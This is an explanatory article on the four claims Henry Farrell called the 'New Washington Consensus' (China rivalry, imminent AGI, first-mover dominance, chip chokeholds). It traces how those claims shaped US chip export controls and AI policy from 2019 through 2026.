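# The "New Washington Consensus" on AI: four claims about China, AGI and chips

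## What are the four claims, and how do they fit together?

The "New Washington Consensus" is a label for four beliefs about China, artificial intelligence and computer chips. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gave them that name in January 2025, in an exchange with Edward Luce of the *Financial Times* in the paper's Swamp Notes newsletter. Farrell, who is a critic of the view, argued that Silicon Valley and US national security officials had come to share these beliefs, and that the beliefs explained how the United States hoped to use its power.

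On 17 February 2025 Farrell and Abraham Newman, another political scientist, published an essay in the *New York Times* on the decline of American economic power. The same day Farrell reprinted his side of the conversation with Luce in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, as *What happens when economic coercion meets the bitcoin bros?* The post reduces the outlook to four claims. Competition between the United States and China "is everything" (the China claim). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is "right around the corner" (the timing claim). Whoever builds it first "is likely to win" (the winner claim). America's big advantage is its "chokehold" over the chips that developers need to train powerful AI (the chip claim).

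Farrell named three people who believed all this: Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser; Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration; and Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He gave most of the credit for shaping the outlook to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Farrell later wrote that he had relied on informal conversations with people in Washington's foreign policy and technology circles, so the list is a well-placed observer's judgement. By August 2025, he was writing in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that the outlook was "visibly crumbling away", partly because Schmidt himself had become less enthusiastic about AGI.

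The name plays on the "Washington Consensus", a term the economist John Williamson coined in 1989 for ten reforms that official Washington thought Latin America needed. They included budget discipline, freer trade and privatization. In *What Should the World Bank Think about the Washington Consensus?*, Williamson (2000) complained that the phrase had become a synonym for free-market dogma. The IMF (2003) conceded that the reforms' results had fallen short of expectations.

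Some people spoke of a "new Washington consensus" before Farrell did, as Sullivan (2023) mentioned in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. They meant the Biden administration's industrial policy, with its public investment in chip factories and clean energy, not Farrell's four claims.

### The terms and the technology

AGI here means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) gives a common definition of AGI as programs that can match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks. By that definition, some commentators on the social network X decided in the last days of 2025 that AGI had already arrived, after Anthropic improved its programming tool Claude Code. On *AI Diffusion Framework*, a podcast from the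 Washington think tank CSIS, Greg Allen described AGI as being as smart as a person and as flexible as a human worker, but able to be scaled up in a way people can't.

Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, described more capable AI. They expected that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering, and able to finish tasks that take people months or years, such as designing new weapons. They called this "a country of geniuses contained in a data center". It is already some way towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

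Two further ideas connect AGI with national power. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which makes progress accelerate. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, possibly permanently. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" and the expectation of a sudden "fast takeoff" became popular in US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

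Developers need thousands of chips and months of training to make a language model, as Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) explains. The model learns by predicting the next word across billions of documents and adjusting its internal numbers when it is wrong. This takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can run side by side, so developers want chips that do many calculations at once. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading ones. Compute is the usual word for the processing power these chips provide.

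AI models have tended to improve with more compute, in a fairly regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates the pattern with made-up figures. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. In this example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

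A technique that makes training twice as efficient would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei thought chips would matter more as methods improve, because companies spend the savings on smarter models. In the illustrative figures, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute scores 20 points lower, and a technique that both adopt raises both scores by the same amount. To close the gap through efficiency alone, the developer with less compute needs a tenfold improvement that its rival does not have. Amodei wrote that gains of that size turn up "every once in a while", but he expected good techniques to spread quickly among American and Chinese laboratories.

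### The claims as one argument

Put together, the claims make a case for a particular policy:

1. Staying ahead of China matters more to the United States than the trade, goodwill and cooperation it would lose by holding China back (the China claim).
2. AGI is only a few years away (the timing claim).
3. The country that builds AGI first will probably gain a large and lasting lead (the winner claim).
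4. Building AGI takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies can keep those chips from China (the chip claim).
5. Therefore the United States should deny China the chips now.

Amodei's essay is the closest to a complete statement of the view by someone who holds it. He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries making very rapid advances in science and weapons. If China did not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He argued that only well-enforced export controls, the rules that forbid selling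 listed goods abroad or require a licence for it, could keep millions of chips out of China, and that they were therefore the most important factor in determining which world would result.

Each premise does a different job, which is easiest to see by taking them away one at a time.

Without the China claim, the United States would have to weigh the policy's drawbacks against all its other aims. In the same 2023 speech, Sullivan said the two countries "can and should work together" on climate, economic stability, health security and food security. Someone who thinks those aims matter as much as the technological contest may accept every other premise and still find that total denial sacrifices too much. The China claim also explains why a Chinese lead would be worse than, say, a British one. Amodei's reason was that Chinese companies answer to an authoritarian government, which would be freer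 to act aggressively if it matched the United States in AI.

The timing claim is about when the policy's benefit arrives. The harm to the United States starts immediately, because chip companies lose sales and China can answer with restrictions of its own, as it has with rare earths, the metals on which much American industry depends. The benefit comes only with AGI. If AGI is two years away, the losses last two years, but if it is twenty years away, the United States bears them for two decades without a decisive gain, and China has all that time to build a chip industry. Amodei said only that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". Imperfect controls are also good enough if AGI is close. Farrell accepted this in Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI*, a post from earlier in January 2025, where he wrote that if the transformation is imminent,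 the United States can get some things wrong and still stay ahead for long enough.

Under the winner claim, even a short lead is valuable. In the same post Farrell quoted an unnamed US official who had told the *Financial Times* that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, "and so every minute counts". In most industries, competitors can tolerate being a year or so behind. Recursive self-improvement would change that because AI would speed up its own development. A follower on the same path might stay exactly one year behind, but that year could cover progress that used to take ten. Farrell guessed that this was the most important support for the whole policy. If AGI could improve itself and advance other technologies too, any leverage over China that the United States used up along the way would look trivial by comparison.

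Amodei wrote of "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead would last, which is more cautious than Farrell's summary, in which the first country is "likely" to win. Amodei also had a reason for denying China chips that doesn't depend on a lead lasting. He thought that even with AI of equal quality, China could direct more talent and money to military uses, and its large industrial base could then help it take a commanding lead. So someone who doubts that a head start lasts may still want chip controls, provided they share that estimate of China and expect very powerful AI soon.

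The timing claim and the winner claim fit together only if AGI means the same thing in both. The people who announced at the end of 2025 that AGI had arrived meant a general system that could do almost any kind of work done on a computer. If they were right, the timing claim is true on their definition, but the winner claim does not follow. A system might do most such work as well as an ordinary employee and still add little to the research that produces better AI, so its owner's lead might not last. The winner claim is plausible only for AI that can do much of the research behind its own successors, or comparable work in weapons and science. Evidence that the first kind of AGI has arrived does not establish when this more capable kind will.

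The chip claim is that restricting exports would slow China down. Without it, even someone certain that the first country to AGI will dominate the century would have no reason to restrict them. It combines three claims: that the best AI will keep needing enormous numbers of advanced chips, that the United States and its allies can stop selling them to China, and that China can neither make nor smuggle enough to compensate. On smuggling, Amodei argued that a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden but $100 billion would be hard to hide, and that a million chips would be hard to move unnoticed.

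### Farrell's doubts

Farrell mainly disputes the timing claim and the chip claim. He told Luce that he did not believe AGI was close, and that future technologies are much harder to control than officials such as Sullivan suppose. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, which suggested to Farrell that Chinese developers could get at least part of the way around the chip restrictions. Amodei saw the same models as an ordinary step in a long fall in costs, and DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, far short of the millions he thought would matter. They disagree partly about what the controls are for. DeepSeek's success is strong evidence against a policy meant to stop China from building good models in 2025, but much weaker evidence against one meant to stop it from building AGI.

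He also had a worry, taken from the writer Dan Wang, that China was concentrating on physical technologies such as renewable energy while the United States focused on virtual ones. If AGI "turns out to be a bust", and Washington has meanwhile squashed renewables, America could be in real trouble. This objection also bears on the China claim, because one can think that competition with China is all-important and still conclude that AGI is the wrong place to compete.

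The scepticism about AGI rests on a view of what current AI is. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argued that it is a basic mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents, and compared them with earlier systems that transformed how people handle information. Farrell has kept this position as AI has improved a great deal. In a November 2026 essay for *The Economist* (featured on his *Public Writing* page), he acknowledged that AI agents were solving major open problems in mathematics, to the discomfort of sceptics who had dismissed the models as "stochastic parrots". He still described the belief in a coming machine god as a faith. He has also broadened his doubts about control into a general case against countries exploiting their hold over others' supplies. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind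 spot*, contends that when every country tries to do this, all of them end up less secure.

### Chip controls without AGI

AGI is not the only possible reason for restricting chips. In his 2023 speech, Sullivan defended the Biden administration's October 2022 controls without mentioning AGI. He said that they covered "a narrow slice of technology" and would stay focused on whatever "could tilt the military balance". He called the approach "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and open trade in the rest. When the administration extended licensing to most of the world in January 2025, officials said that they wanted to keep AI from fuelling Beijing's military development, as Axios' *AI+* (2025) reported.

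That case needs only two modest premises, that China is a serious military rival and that advanced chips help armies, and neither involves a deadline. These premises justify keeping certain chips from the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers for as long as the military benefit exceeds the lost trade, which officials can judge much as they would for jet engines. To justify trying to hold back China's whole AI industry, almost regardless of the downsides, a policymaker also needs something like the timing claim and the winner claim, or Amodei's fear of what China would do at parity.

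People with quite different beliefs can therefore support the same rule, so a vote or a speech in favour of chip controls is weak evidence that someone expects AGI. Farrell counted Sullivan among the believers, for example, but Sullivan's public argument in 2023 did not depend on AGI.

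## Who brought the claims into US policy, and who holds them now?

A few White House officials turned the chip claim into policy in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared and before talk of imminent AGI caught on in Washington. Much of the early support for the chip controls therefore came from people with no particular view about AGI, so it is hard to say how many people ever held all four claims at once.

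### From a think tank to the White House

Graham Webster, who studies technology and geopolitics at Stanford, interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts about the 2022 decision for WIRED's August 2025 article *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. His account of the AI side of the decision starts in early 2019 with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation aligned with the effective altruism movement whose work includes risks from advanced AI, funded CSET with $55 million.

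In 2020 three CSET scholars published work on China's access to chips. In February Tarun Chhabra co-wrote a report recommending that the United States and its main allies coordinate the terms on which they export leading AI chips to China. In April Saif Khan co-wrote a paper supporting export controls on chipmaking machines, so that China would stay "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". In August Ben Buchanan argued that computing power was a key input to a country's AI, and that the United States was running out of time to limit China's access to it.

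In a late 2025 podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan explained where his confidence came from. He said the strongest technical signal was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Amodei and others who went on to found Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, looked like further evidence.

Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and which included Matheny, also called for coordinated controls with allies on exports of chipmaking equipment. In its 2021 report, the Commission asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Farrell credited Schmidt above all, but Webster's evidence points more towards the CSET group. Matheny, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan all went to work on AI policy in the Biden White House, and Chris McGuire, who had worked on the Commission's final report, joined the effort from the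 State Department.

Once in government, the group went further than Khan's paper. Controls on chipmaking machines would stop China from developing its own Nvidia, but Chinese developers could still buy the best American chips. In 2020 the aim had been to keep China dependent on American suppliers. By 2021 some officials thought this was no longer enough, and they began to build support for cutting off the chips themselves.

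Sullivan announced the change in September 2022. For years American officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in chips, but now, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Chhabra defended this goal in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said the Western allies never set out to give the Soviet Union technology two generations old during the Cold War. That approach became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival preparing to fight it, and he thought China had ended those conditions.

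The Biden administration inherited the legal tools for its chip controls. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019, and in 2020 it applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, told Webster that the government then "started using it like candy". Ordinary concerns about armies, human rights and fair trade had been enough to justify those earlier moves. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the same approach to all of China, restricting both the most advanced AI chips and the specialized tools for making them.

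### What the officials were afraid of

Officially, the controls were meant to slow China's military modernization and to curb surveillance that abused human rights. The former officials whom Webster interviewed described a wider range of fears. Some said they were explicitly thinking about AGI. Others had worried about particular AI abilities, such as automated hacking, synthetic bioweapons or much more powerful propaganda. Some had hardly considered AI, and pointed to reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to develop chips for a supercomputer that helped to design hypersonic missiles. Some also accepted the reasoning behind the winner claim, that AI that helps to build better AI would compound a country's lead.

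Two members of the group have since described the public justification differently. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the officials had talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that everything they said was true. Chhabra agreed that the chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions and design weapons, and that this was the easiest point for people to grasp in 2022. But he conceded that such uses were too small for export controls to affect much, and said that the development of language models had been "a big focus". His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that at most 2% of the chips went directly to uses like nuclear modelling.

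If that guess is roughly right, weapons design alone can't explain a rule that covers a whole country's supply. Expectations about AI must have been a large part of the reason, and AGI was the most ambitious of those expectations. These recollections date from 2025, though, after several years in which language models had made the group look far-sighted, and Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic when he gave his. The 2020 papers are more reliable evidence of what the group believed beforehand. Webster describes them as being about computing power and dependence on suppliers.

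Critics put more emphasis on where the ideas came from. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint to people working on AI alignment, the study of how to keep advanced AI doing what humans intend, and in particular to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In its account, Sullivan, critics of China in Congress and Washington think tanks then adopted chokepoints as a weapon against China. This fits Matheny, who had worked at that institute, but it fits other officials less well. Estevez had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon, and he told Webster that military planners would prefer a technologically backward adversary whether or not AI was about to reach a turning point. His pitch to the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines, was simply that AI is the future.

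Not everyone in the Biden administration expected the controls to hold China back for long. Webster recounts that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. Near the end of Biden's term, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the *Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She described the controls as "speed bumps". A person can support the controls as a way to slow China without thinking that they decide who leads the century.

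The China claim had limits too. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) describes the policy Chhabra and his colleagues worked under as strategic competition "with an eye toward coexistence". The mood on AI was harsher. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation about AI with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

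### The argument with AGI at its centre

By 2024 several writers had publicly combined the four claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the starkest version in June 2024 in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected that automated researchers could then compress a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less, so a lead of a few months could be decisive. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, now manages more than $1.5 billion.

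Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, proposes a more diplomatic plan, which he called an "entente" and credited to a draft from RAND, the research organization that Matheny had left the White House to run. A group of allied countries would build up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian governments a share in AI's economic benefits if they moved towards liberal democracy. Governments that refused would face a confrontation with a coalition whose armies had better AI. The coalition's lead would have to last long enough to bargain with, because rivals that could match its AI within a year would have little reason to accept its terms.

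In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body Congress created in 2000, urged Congress as its first recommendation to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to and acquiring AGI. The recommendation was not binding, but it put the timing and winner claims into an official document from a bipartisan panel. Neither claim had appeared in the 2022 controls.

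The most recent full statement is Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, which describes two possible worlds. In the first, Washington has stopped Chinese companies from getting American chips through smugglers and foreign data centres. It has also disrupted distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its ability cheaply. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and their lead is growing. In the second world, Washington does neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and army, and by selling cheap systems abroad that are good enough for most buyers.

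Anthropic expects "transformative AI", meaning Amodei's country of geniuses in a data center, to arrive by 2028. It accepts the China claim and the chip claim with few reservations. Its position on the winner claim is less clear. The company objects to the word "race" because it can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It instead describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic upheaval. Yet the same paper includes the central mechanism of the winner claim: more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and the resulting models help build their successors, so an advantage in chips becomes "a durable lead in AI itself". The value of a 12 to 24 month lead depends on the strength of that loop. Anthropic also has a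 commercial interest in how much such a lead matters, since Chinese companies that distil its models compete with it on price.

### A rival idea of what winning means

The second Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has the tagline "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World (2025) noted, and opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Under the plan, the US would achieve dominance mostly through diffusion, the spread of AI use across an economy or, in this case, the world market. David Sacks, the technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a situation in which "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and applications.

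An executive order of the same month made this idea policy. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (George Mason University, 2025) requires the United States to lead in developing the most advanced AI and to ensure that countries worldwide adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (The White House, 2025), presents exports as the way to "maintain technological dominance", and neither purpose depends on when AGI arrives.

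Sacks and Amodei can disagree about whether selling a chip to a Chinese company helps America, mainly because they expect different things from the next few years. If AI is like electricity or the internet, and its benefits come slowly as businesses reorganize around it, a country gains influence by having many customers who would find it expensive to switch. In that case, the sale keeps a customer away from Huawei. But if AI will soon do the research that produces better AI, the same chip could help a rival at a critical time.

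Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. In a 2020 paper, Khan also argued for keeping China dependent on foreign chips, but through controls on chipmaking machines. Chhabra, who once worked alongside Khan, now rejects the idea of dependence altogether. He told ChinaTalk that in one industry after another, China has bought a technology until it could make its own, then forced out the American supplier.

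The Action Plan reflects more than Sacks's view. Buchanan pointed out that it also favours tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which the administration had not yet imposed as of late 2025. Dean Ball, the plan's organizing author, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that each federal agency sent in comments and whoever "held the pen" settled the conflicts. Ball, at the White House science office, had that role for most of the process.

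Ball also gave an administrative reason why the older view lost influence. He had heard that White House staff heavily influenced Biden's chip controls, whereas Trump's White House generally left such rules to the Commerce Department. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganized the National Security Council, and much of its work on AI passed to Ball's office. The chip policy had relied on a few specialists whom the national security adviser listened to, and after January 2025 nobody in that position was making the case for it.

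### Who accepts which claim

The table gives the positions of the main people and groups. A dash marks an unclear position.

| | China claim | Timing claim | Winner claim | Chip claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepts | Accepts, by 2028 | Accepts in part | Accepts |
| Jake Sullivan | Accepts, with room for cooperation | Treats AGI as possible | Wants as large a lead as possible | Accepts |
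| Ben Buchanan | Accepts | Does not rely on it | Thinks a lead only buys time | Accepts |
| Eric Schmidt, since August 2025 | Accepts | Unsure | Puts more weight on using AI | – |
| David Sacks | Accepts, as a contest for markets | – | Defines winning as market share | Would sell more freely |
| Sriram Krishnan | – | Rejects | – | – |
| Jensen Huang | – | – | Defines winning as sharing technology | Would sell more freely |
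| Donald Trump | Accepts | – | Wants America to lead | Inconsistent |
| Most of Congress | Accepts | No common view | No common view | Accepts |

**China.** Almost everyone accepts some version of this claim, but the versions differ. Sullivan has treated AI as a source of advantage over China while also wanting to cooperate on other problems. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks they will go better if the United States is well ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the real danger to AI safety is letting any other country set the global standard. Yet in spring 2026, according to Transformer, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he would lead possible official talks with China about AI. The most prominent dissenter in Congress is Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Conservatives attacked him for appearing on Capitol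 Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on regulating AI.

Anthropic most clearly believes that AGI is near. Chhabra said in September 2025 that the company still expected transformative abilities within three years, and argued that even a 60% or 70% chance of this would have large consequences for American strategy. Sullivan is more guarded. In 2022 he ran an exercise from the White House Situation Room on how an AI contest with China might unfold, including the possible arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026). In that interview he defended the chip controls without predicting when AGI would come. Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He said this before the AI advances of autumn 2026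 and may have changed his mind since.

Not everyone who takes very powerful AI seriously wants to race for it. Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in early December 2026 and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and that people may not be able to control AI that improves itself without limits. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes both warnings.

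Schmidt changed his mind about this claim more than about the others. On 19 August 2025 he and Selina Xu, an analyst of China and technology, wrote in the *New York Times* that nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was leading the United States to neglect AI that already exists, while China concentrated on putting that AI to work. Schmidt kept the China claim but dropped the confident timetable, and he now saw the contest as one over using AI rather than inventing it. He had doubts about a dash for AGI even before that. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in March 2025 with Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, warned that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals to respond. Schmidt's shift alone is weak evidence for Farrell's verdict that the whole outlook was crumbling.

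**Winning.** Hardly anyone in the table defends the winner claim in its strong form, in which the first country to AGI dominates for good. Buchanan said that even the best defence of the compute lead is that "it buys us time", and that a country which wastes the time gets "zero points". He gave the example of the tank, which Britain and France had in the First World War but did little with afterwards, and which Germany then used to overrun much of Europe. He would "never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence", though he would not advise one to give up its lead in AI either. Buchanan and Chhabra now both divide the contest into three parts: building the best models, spreading them through the world, and using them for national security (Chhabra includes the wider economy in the last part). These divisions, like Anthropic's four fronts, put the supporters of chip controls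 closer to Sacks than their quarrel suggests. They too want the world to use American AI, and Anthropic praises the administration's export programme. They disagree with him about whether China should be among the customers.

**Chips.** Sullivan holds the chip claim firmly. In his view, China has the power, money and talent for advanced AI, and its main constraint is chips. He also argued that selling good American chips to Chinese companies could undermine Sacks's own goal of a world that runs on American technology, because those companies could fill data centres abroad with the chips and serve Chinese models to the rest of the world. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, takes the opposite side. His company has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Nvidia makes the chips, so its commercial stake is at least as large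 as Anthropic's.

In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue after Huang reportedly lobbied Trump. Trump called the chip "obsolete". By January 2026 he had also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. Sullivan told The Verge that his 2022 exercise had not covered the possibility of an American government rolling back its own controls. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said.

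Congress has supported chip controls more steadily. Both parties welcomed the Biden controls, and Republican lawmakers wanted more, according to The Wire China's *walling off china* (2025). When the administration moved to allow H20 sales again in July 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, objected publicly. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a bill to make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely in foreign data centres, but by May the Senate had not passed it.

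### Does "consensus" fit?

There is a consensus on the China claim and, in Congress, on the chip claim. There has never been one on the timing claim or the winner claim, which even the officials who wrote the 2022 controls didn't all share. For about two years, people who believed AGI was imminent and people who wanted to hobble the Chinese army supported the same rules, so outsiders could easily mistake them for one school of thought. Farrell was right that a set of ideas linked Silicon Valley to the national security establishment, but "coalition" would have been a better word than "consensus" because the two groups supported the same policies for different reasons.

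By the summer of 2026, officials in the executive branch could not agree on how to respond to Chinese companies' increasingly powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. "It's not an argument with two sides, it's an argument with ten sides," a senior White House official told Hugo Lowell of WIRED. Bessent took perhaps the hardest line. He called distillation "IP theft", threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions, and privately warned that the United States and its allies would lose the race unless they built open-weight models of their own. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also wanted to crack down on distillation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls, took a middle position and played down the abilities of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sacks, who had left his post in March but still had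 direct access to Trump, told his followers on X that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

Personal access often decided the outcome. Cabinet members took their proposals to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, whose decision was usually final. In June, Sacks intervened at the last minute to weaken an executive order on the most powerful models. The signed order asked companies to give the government about a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

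The hawks still win some of these arguments. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the remote use of American chips in third countries, a gap the House had voted to close in January. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This differs from the practice Ball described in 2025, when the White House let Commerce write its own rules. Within a single year, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its second-best chip and moved to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad.

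### What "super intelligence" means in official documents

The bureau's announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", which officials used to call AI chips and servers. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in the executive branch's communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Readers of policy documents could mistake the new phrase for a sign that the government now believes in superintelligence in the strict sense.

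The order's definition rules that out. It applies "super intelligence" to whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, which Giella quotes as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that humans set. That includes spam filters. As the order stands, an official who writes "super intelligence" is therefore making no claim about how capable AI is or will be. The meaning could still change, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

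The order enthusiastically describes today's leading systems as far beyond what anyone imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and as the start of "a new era". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the renaming an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump said in December that "it's not artificial, it's super", and then that "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that". These remarks are hardly a forecast of AGI, but they suggest that he thinks AI is powerful and perhaps somewhat dangerous.

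The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is similar. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that its job is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which Trump said many people consider bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees AI as a security matter. In the announcement, Trump did not give a date for AGI or claim that the first country to build it would win for good.

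Some politicians still treat superintelligence as a real threshold, a distinction that official usage no longer reflects. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would not adopt the new term except for a leading model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it.

The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, shows how little the policy itself has changed. Its headline announces a race for "super intelligence", but the administration was already making that claim in other words. Trump's November 2025 order on AI for science, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, described "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. According to the website, whoever builds "the largest SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. This is a kind of winner claim, but the winner is the country with the most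 users, as it was for Sacks in 2025. The website also includes the July 2025 order on exporting the American AI technology stack, under the new name "The American SI Stack".

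## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

On the evidence up to December 2026, the United States and China are only partly racing for the same thing. China's leaders want their country to lead the world in AI, and several Chinese companies want to build AGI. But the government has not made AGI its main goal, and it has not committed the country's computing power to reaching it first. Americans who argue about the race often assume that it has done both.

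### What Beijing has promised

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017. That year the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

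The 2017 plan does mention something like AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, points out that the State Council's definition of new-generation AI included models and theory for "general artificial intelligence". It argues that the Communist Party has seen AGI as part of the frontier from the start.

That argument depends on how a Chinese term is translated. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The second could be any system that does many jobs instead of one, including an ordinary chatbot, which falls well short of what Americans usually mean by AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, wrote in his newsletter, High Capacity, about the city of Beijing's measures for promoting this kind of AI. He found the usual support for computing, data and applications,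 and thought the city's officials used "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably.

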